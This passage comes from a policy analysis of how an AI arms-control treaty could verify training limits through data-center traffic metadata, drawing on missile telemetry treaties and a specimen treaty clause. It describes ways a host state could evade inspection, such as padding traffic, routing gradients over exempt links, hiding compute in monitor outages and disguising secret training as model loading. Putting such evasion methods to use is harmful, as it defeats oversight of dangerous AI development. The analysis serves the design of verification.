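The two countries did exchange telemetry under these rules. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the critics were right about the choice of launches, because the commission worked in private and neither side could publish the other's data without agreement.

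The arrangement ended along with wider cooperation. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June 2023 the United States stopped giving Russia telemetry from American launches. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

### Lessons for a metadata clause

An AI treaty that allowed encryption "unless it impedes verification" would probably recreate the SALT II dispute. If a host padded its traffic and the inspector objected, the inspector would have to explain which pattern the padding had hidden, and a dishonest host could use the explanation to hide that pattern better. If the treaty instead listed the facts that had to stay readable, the inspector would only have to point out that one was missing.

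A fixed list would go out of date quickly, because network equipment changes much faster than missiles do. START I suggests two remedies. Its drafters combined a general duty with a list of banned practices, so a new way of denying access would still have violated the treaty. They also let a commission update technical details. A commission for an AI treaty would probably have to meet more often, and its power to make changes would need limits, since a small change to a field or time interval can reveal far more about a host's models.

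The requirement to report an acceleration profile is also worth copying. If a host could choose what its network cards measured, it might switch to cards that didn't count something important. A duty to report a particular result, such as the bytes leaving each group of accelerators, would apply whatever equipment the host used.

Inspectors would need interpretive data to read traffic records, just as they did to read missile telemetry tapes. LLMPrism, the system that reconstructed training jobs from flow records, needed a map showing which accelerators were in which server. Without a map, an inspector who saw thousands of addresses exchanging data might not know whether they belonged to one rack or fifty. Operators also move and rename machines, so an old map could be misleading. New START required a complete explanation for every launch, and a similar rule would make sense here, perhaps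 requiring a new map whenever the network changed.

Who chooses the sample matters even more for data centers than it did for missiles. If a host trains a forbidden model on 20 days out of 100 and has to open its detailed records for five, an inspector who picks the days at random has a 68% chance of hitting at least one of the 20. A host that picks the days itself can avoid all 20. New START could tolerate selection by the host because the United States had other ways to check the treaty's limits, but a treaty that relied on traffic records to detect training could not tolerate it.

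Exceptions also need protection against misuse, as the rule on reentry vehicle transmitters did. If a metadata clause exempted storage traffic, a host could send gradients through the storage system, much as the volunteers who trained Covenant-72B exchanged updates through cloud storage. The clause would have to ban training exchanges on exempt links and give inspectors a way to detect them, such as a byte count.

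A ban on public release would protect less in an AI treaty than it did in START I. The main danger for a missile builder was the rival's military, which received the data anyway. An AI company would also worry about competitors in the rival state. Officials there could give them its traffic records without publishing anything, and the company might never find out. The treaty would therefore need rules on who could see the records and how they could use them.

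### Where the analogy fails

Missile telemetry was broadcast through open air, so either side could record it from outside the other's territory and would have tried to even without a treaty. The telemetry rules therefore mostly preserved and improved an existing source of intelligence. Traffic inside a data center travels through cables in a guarded building, so an inspector can't lawfully record it without the host's cooperation. Unless the inspector has a tap, they also can't independently check what the host hands over. If the treaty collapsed, missile analysts could still intercept telemetry, but a data center inspector would lose the taps.

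Data centers produce far more data than missile tests. A missile test lasts less than an hour, and New START covered at most five a year on each side. A data center with 10,000 network cards, each reporting once a minute, produces 14.4 million records a day. Analysts could study every missile test individually and ask about a gap in a single tape, but data center inspectors would have to rely on software and statistics. Accidental faults would also be common.

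START I required the testing side to make the content of its telemetry readable, because the content was the evidence. A metadata clause would instead leave the content encrypted, which is easier for hosts to accept but gives inspectors weaker evidence. An acceleration reading is direct evidence of a missile's mass, whereas a burst of traffic between two servers may have several innocent explanations.

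Encryption matters more to data center operators than it did to missile testers. A government could choose to test a missile without encryption and accept the consequences itself. A data center operator has to protect customers' prompts and model weights, so a ban as broad as START I's would be unacceptable if it covered payloads. Data center traffic also reveals commercial information, such as customer demand, that has no counterpart in a missile test.

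An AI treaty would probably face a version of Russia's objection to equal rules. If one country trained most of the world's largest models, identical reporting duties would expose more of its work. New START dealt with the objection by having each side share telemetry from an equal number of launches. But monitoring equal numbers of data centers or days wouldn't necessarily reveal equal amounts of each country's work, and a cap on the number of monitored sites would leave the rest free for hidden training.

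China was not a party to any of the three treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union had argued over telemetry for more than a decade before they agreed on START I's tapes and playback machines, and they already had a commission for such disputes. The United States and China would start without that experience.

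## How could a clause be written that both sides would accept?

A workable clause has to let the inspector see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the host would be safer without a treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this tradeoff between transparency and security is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when a deal would leave both sides better off.

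### The tradeoff

Coe and Vaynman model two states. One could secretly build a new weapon, and the other tries to find out whether it is doing so. In each period, the secret project costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability τ. The deal ends if the other state detects the project or if the finished weapon becomes public. Leaving out the model's discount on future payoffs, cheating isn't worthwhile if

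S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

G is what the cheater would gain from a finished weapon. S is the value the deal creates for the two states together, which is the most the cheater could lose by ending it.

Suppose S is 10, k is 1 and λ is 10%. Monitoring then needs at least a 22% chance of detecting the project in each period if G is 40, and at least a 67% chance if G is 80. A state that expected a decisive advantage from secretly training a powerful AI model would therefore have to be monitored very closely.

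There is also an upper limit on how much monitoring a deal can include. Monitoring may show the inspecting state how to win a war or an arms race against the host, and if it reveals enough, that state would rather use the knowledge than keep the deal. The host can foresee this and refuse. A deal is possible only if the host can safely allow more monitoring than is needed to deter cheating. If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

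Coe and Vaynman find the tradeoff in several failed negotiations. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

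The tradeoff is worst when a banned activity resembles a permitted one and takes place near other secrets. Both are true of AI data centers, where the same chips can train models and serve users, and the buildings also hold model weights and customers' data. Harack and colleagues add that the tradeoff depends on how much irrelevant information comes with the evidence and on what the other side's intelligence agencies already know. If a mechanism could prove compliance and reveal nothing else, there might be no tradeoff. They think workable compromises are likely for most of the AI agreements they examine, though checking rules on computation would take a few years of work on special monitoring hardware.

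A threshold flag reveals almost nothing beyond whether the threshold was crossed, which may be too little to deter cheating. Full flow summaries make cheating much easier to detect but may reveal more than a host can accept.

### What a published draft treaty provides

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed public model text. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would run the monitoring.

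Article VII allows that body to use inspectors, cameras, repeated computations and measurements of power, heat and "networking characteristics". The body may also limit the bandwidth between chips. If no method gives enough assurance, the chips must stay off. Article V requires a register of chips and their interconnects, updated every 90 days. The register would give inspectors some of the information they need to interpret traffic records, though it could be out of date.

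The draft has no rule on encrypting traffic. The closest provision is in Article X, which bans "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". National technical means are a state's own satellites, intercepts and other remote surveillance. Scher and colleagues took this language from the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, including the word "impede", which caused so much trouble in SALT II. The draft leaves unsettled whether encryption or padding counts as concealment. A host could argue that encryption protects its customers and isn't concealment, and an inspector could argue that padding is concealment.

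Its protection of secrets is also limited. The technical body must take precautions with commercial and state secrets, and may use more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. But it must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. If a French company's traffic records reached the body, both governments would get them. A host can therefore reliably protect a secret only by keeping it out of the reports.

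Another weakness is that special inspections of suspected sites need consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A metadata clause would need its own way to resolve a suspicious reading.

### The host's objections

**Security standards.** US government guidance on "zero trust" security, which treats an internal network as no safer than the internet, tells operators to secure all communication wherever it travels. A host could object that readable metadata would violate such rules, but they mainly protect content, and common encryption protocols already leave addresses readable. The White House's 2022 zero-trust strategy tells federal agencies to look for anomalies in the metadata of traffic they don't decrypt. If a standard did require the host to hide a header, a network card or switch could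 report the same facts to the inspector over an encrypted connection. This is another reason for the clause to list facts instead of protocols.

**Secrecy and data-export laws.** China's Data Security Law requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency, and companies need a security assessment to export data that the government considers important. In the United States, sharing controlled technology with a foreign person can count as an export and require a license. A 2025 Justice Department rule restricts transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to China and might cover traffic logs that include users' network addresses.

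A joint declaration by two presidents wouldn't change any of these laws. Each country would probably have to pass legislation, as the United States did in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Reports in a fixed format would make this easier, because officials could approve the format once instead of reviewing each day's data. Combining all outside addresses into a single total would remove most of the personal information.

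A host could reasonably object that traffic records would help others target or sabotage its data centers. Article XII of the Scher draft would authorize cyberattacks and military strikes to stop forbidden AI development, and according to the draft's commentary, concentrating chips makes them easier to disable.

A large site's location is hard to keep secret, since Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s. The records would reveal internal details, such as which links matter most and when a long training run is about to finish. To limit this, the host could identify pods in its reports by random numbers and keep the map that matches numbers to pods inside the building. Passive splitters would also make sabotage harder, because they can't send anything into the network. Inspectors who consulted the map on site would still learn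 the layout, and some of them might work for an intelligence agency.

**Foreign devices.** A recent argument over chip tracking shows how much trouble the suspicion of hidden functions can cause.

### The dispute over chip tracking

US officials want to track AI chips because of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Two months later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*).

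Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety, in *The Chip Security Act*, answers that the bill of that name doesn't require any of these. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, argues that compulsory tracking would make chips less secure. It compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for US investigators. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the design, and only one commercial phone used the chip.

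The two sides also disagree about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, treaty negotiators should ask for a demonstration before they accept that a measurement is impossible.

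On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The three bills aren't law yet. Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

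The H20 is built mainly for computing, yet the mere possibility of a hidden function led to a diplomatic incident. A device built only to report to a foreign government would probably attract more suspicion. CSIS also expects concern about built-in telemetry to push some buyers toward other suppliers. If a treaty relied on network cards from American companies, China would have a strong reason to replace them.

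A treaty has some advantages over chip tracking, which one government imposes on another country's buyers. The duties would apply to both sides, and the host would know where each device was and could check every bit it sent out. The parties could also offer a choice of methods. Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version of the act a House committee passed in March would accept periodic on-site audits instead of electronic tracking. Rehman objects that predictable audits give a cheater time to move the evidence, so a treaty that offered this choice should make the visits random.

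### A specimen clause

The following text is only an illustration. It doesn't come from any treaty or negotiation, and its numbers are placeholders.

1. **Scope.** This article applies to every declared data center with more than 100 accelerators. The Technical Annex shall divide each site into pods of at most 256 accelerators. Monitors shall cover every link that crosses the boundary of a pod or of the building.
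2. **Encryption.** The host may encrypt any payload with keys that it alone holds. It shall not use encryption, padding, tunnels or unlisted links to hide or falsify a fact listed in the Annex.
3. **Reports.** The host shall report at the grade that the Annex gives for the site:
   - *Grade 1, threshold flags:* for each pod and hour, whether incoming traffic exceeded the pod's limit, and whether outgoing traffic did.
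   - *Grade 2, interval totals:* for each pod and hour, the bytes received and sent, with separate totals for other pods, storage and the outside world.
   - *Grade 3, full flow summaries:* for each flow across a pod's boundary, the endpoints, start time, duration, bytes and packets. The host shall combine all outside addresses into one.
4. **Sealed records.** At every grade, the host shall keep Grade 3 records on site for 180 days and give the inspector a daily hash commitment to them. It shall log each model load before the load begins.
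5. **Signatures.** A module from the host and a module from the inspector shall both sign every report, using a method that allows only one valid signature.
6. **Confidentiality.** Only officials on an agreed list may see the reports, and only to check compliance. They shall not share them with any company or use them to plan an attack.
7. **Outages.** The host shall report a failed monitor within one hour, and shall disconnect any link that stays unmonitored for six hours. Outages shall not exceed 0.1% of a site's pod-hours in any month.
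8. **Changes.** A joint commission may update the Annex when protocols change. It shall not add a fact, shorten an interval or raise a site's grade without the consent of both governments. The host shall give 60 days' notice of any protocol change that affects a listed fact.
9. **Anomalies.** If traffic exceeds a limit or contradicts a declaration, the host shall explain within 24 hours, or within four hours if more than 20 pods are involved. If the inspector is not satisfied, the host shall open the sealed records for those pods and hours within a further 48 hours. If doubt remains, the host shall switch the pods off until inspectors have examined them.

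### Why the parts take this form

The clause's scope depends on how much training the treaty allows. Scher and colleagues set a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which by their figures 100 H100s would reach in 117 days and 1,000 in less than 12. A single pod of 256 could reach it in about 46 days, and inspectors wouldn't measure any of the pod's internal traffic under the clause. Pods would have to shrink to around 32 accelerators, which would need a year to reach the limit. The newest racks already hold 72 GPUs, so inspectors would also need evidence from inside the pod, such as power readings.

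The Annex would contain the details that engineers need to be able to change, including byte positions, counting and rounding rules, record order and the limit for each pod. It would also say who supplies the monitors. Rivals would probably want inspectors' taps, while friendlier states might accept attested network cards.

One-hour intervals are enough for checking a limit on total traffic. Separate flags for incoming and outgoing traffic would help distinguish loading a model, which is nearly all incoming, from the usual two-way exchange of gradients. For a site with 391 pods, they would increase the daily report from only 1.2 to 2.3 kilobytes.

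The encryption rule refers to a fixed list of facts to avoid repeating the SALT II dispute, and the double signature prevents either side from forging a report alone.

The confidentiality rule is the hardest to enforce. International Atomic Energy Agency staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but no one could realistically prosecute a rival's intelligence analysts under a treaty. This is another reason to report as little as possible and keep the details sealed in the data center.

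The outage allowance could hide a lot of computing. For a site with 100,000 H100s, 0.1% of a month is about 72,000 accelerator-hours. At 40% of their maximum speed, the chips could perform around 10²³ operations in that time, which is the Scher draft's entire limit for further training of an existing model. The host would have to make hundreds of monitors fail together, which inspectors would notice, but negotiators should still base the allowance on how much computing it could hide.

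Scher and colleagues give a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain, which is probably fast enough for one pod. But by their figures, 10,000 H100s could reach the training limit in 1.2 days, so the specimen sets a shorter deadline when many pods are involved. Their draft also lets the head of the technical body change certain limits for 30 days in an emergency without prior approval. The specimen leaves out this power because a sudden demand for more detailed traffic records could permanently expose the host's secrets.

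Grade 1 suits sites that only serve users, while Grade 3, or at least Grade 2, makes more sense at sites permitted to train large models. Choosing a grade for military sites is harder. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive facilities but warn that other states may find this unfair. A host that wanted to cheat could also put a secret project at one of these facilities. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book on arms control that states expecting deception sometimes take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. If that holds for the United States and China, they might find it easier to agree on Grade 3 at a few sites than on Grade 1 everywhere.

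### A test case: six hours over the limit

Suppose pod 17 has 256 accelerators that the host has declared for serving users, and a limit of 50 gigabytes an hour in each direction. Its incoming traffic exceeds the limit from 01:00 to 07:00. The host says the pod was loading a model with 405 billion weights, or 810 gigabytes. A bandwidth limiter holds each pod to 300 megabits a second, which is 135 gigabytes an hour, so the load would take six hours. (Without the limiter, a single 400-gigabit link could deliver the model in 16 seconds, and the host's story would be hard to believe.)

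There are at least two less innocent explanations. Pod 17 could be combining updates for a secret training run on 13 other pods. Every 12 minutes, each of them would upload a two-gigabyte update to storage, about the size of Covenant-72B's updates. Pod 17 would download all 13 and upload a combined update of the same size. The other pods would stay well below their limits. Alternatively, pod 17 could be downloading 810 gigabytes of text, or about 405 billion tokens, to train a model by itself.

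| What pod 17 was doing | Grade 1: over the limit? | Grade 2: traffic with storage per hour | Grade 3: pattern of flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the model | Incoming yes, outgoing no | 135 gigabytes in, almost none out | A series of downloads from storage |
| Combining updates from 13 pods | Incoming yes, outgoing no | 130 gigabytes in, 10 out | Downloads that match uploads from other pods, repeated every 12 minutes |
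| Receiving training data | Incoming yes, outgoing no | 135 gigabytes in, almost none out | A series of downloads from storage |

At Grade 1, all three look the same. The inspector can work out that the pod received more than 300 gigabytes, because it received more than 50 gigabytes in each of six hours, and at most 810, because of the limiter. This range would disprove a claim that the pod had loaded a 200-gigabyte model once, but it can't confirm the host's actual claim.

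Grade 2 shows whether the total matches the model. Loading the model would take 810 gigabytes, while combining updates would bring in 780, so a dishonest host could name a slightly smaller model. The better clue is the 60 gigabytes that pod 17 would have sent to storage while combining updates, since loading a model doesn't require any uploads. The host might say the uploads were backups or logs, and the inspector could compare them with the pod's uploads on other nights.

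Confirming the host's explanation at Grade 2 also reveals the size of its model. The Annex could hide the size by reporting each hourly total as a range, such as 128 to 256 gigabytes. But then the six-hour total could be anything from 768 to 1,536 gigabytes, which would fit all three explanations. A host that insisted on ranges this wide would have to accept more requests to open its sealed records.

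At Grade 3, the inspector could match 390 downloads by pod 17 with earlier uploads of the same size from 13 other pods. That pattern would be very hard to explain as loading a model. If the site normally reported at Grade 1 or 2, the inspector could still get this evidence from the sealed records within three days of asking for an explanation.

Under Grade 3, the inspector still can't tell the model from the training data, because both arrive as large files from storage. A load log entry made before 01:00 would show that the host hadn't invented its story afterward, but the entry could still be false. The inspector could check whether pod 17's user traffic returned to its usual level, although a host could fake that too. Power readings might show whether the pod had started training. Comparing the delivered files with a registered copy of the model would establish what the pod had received.
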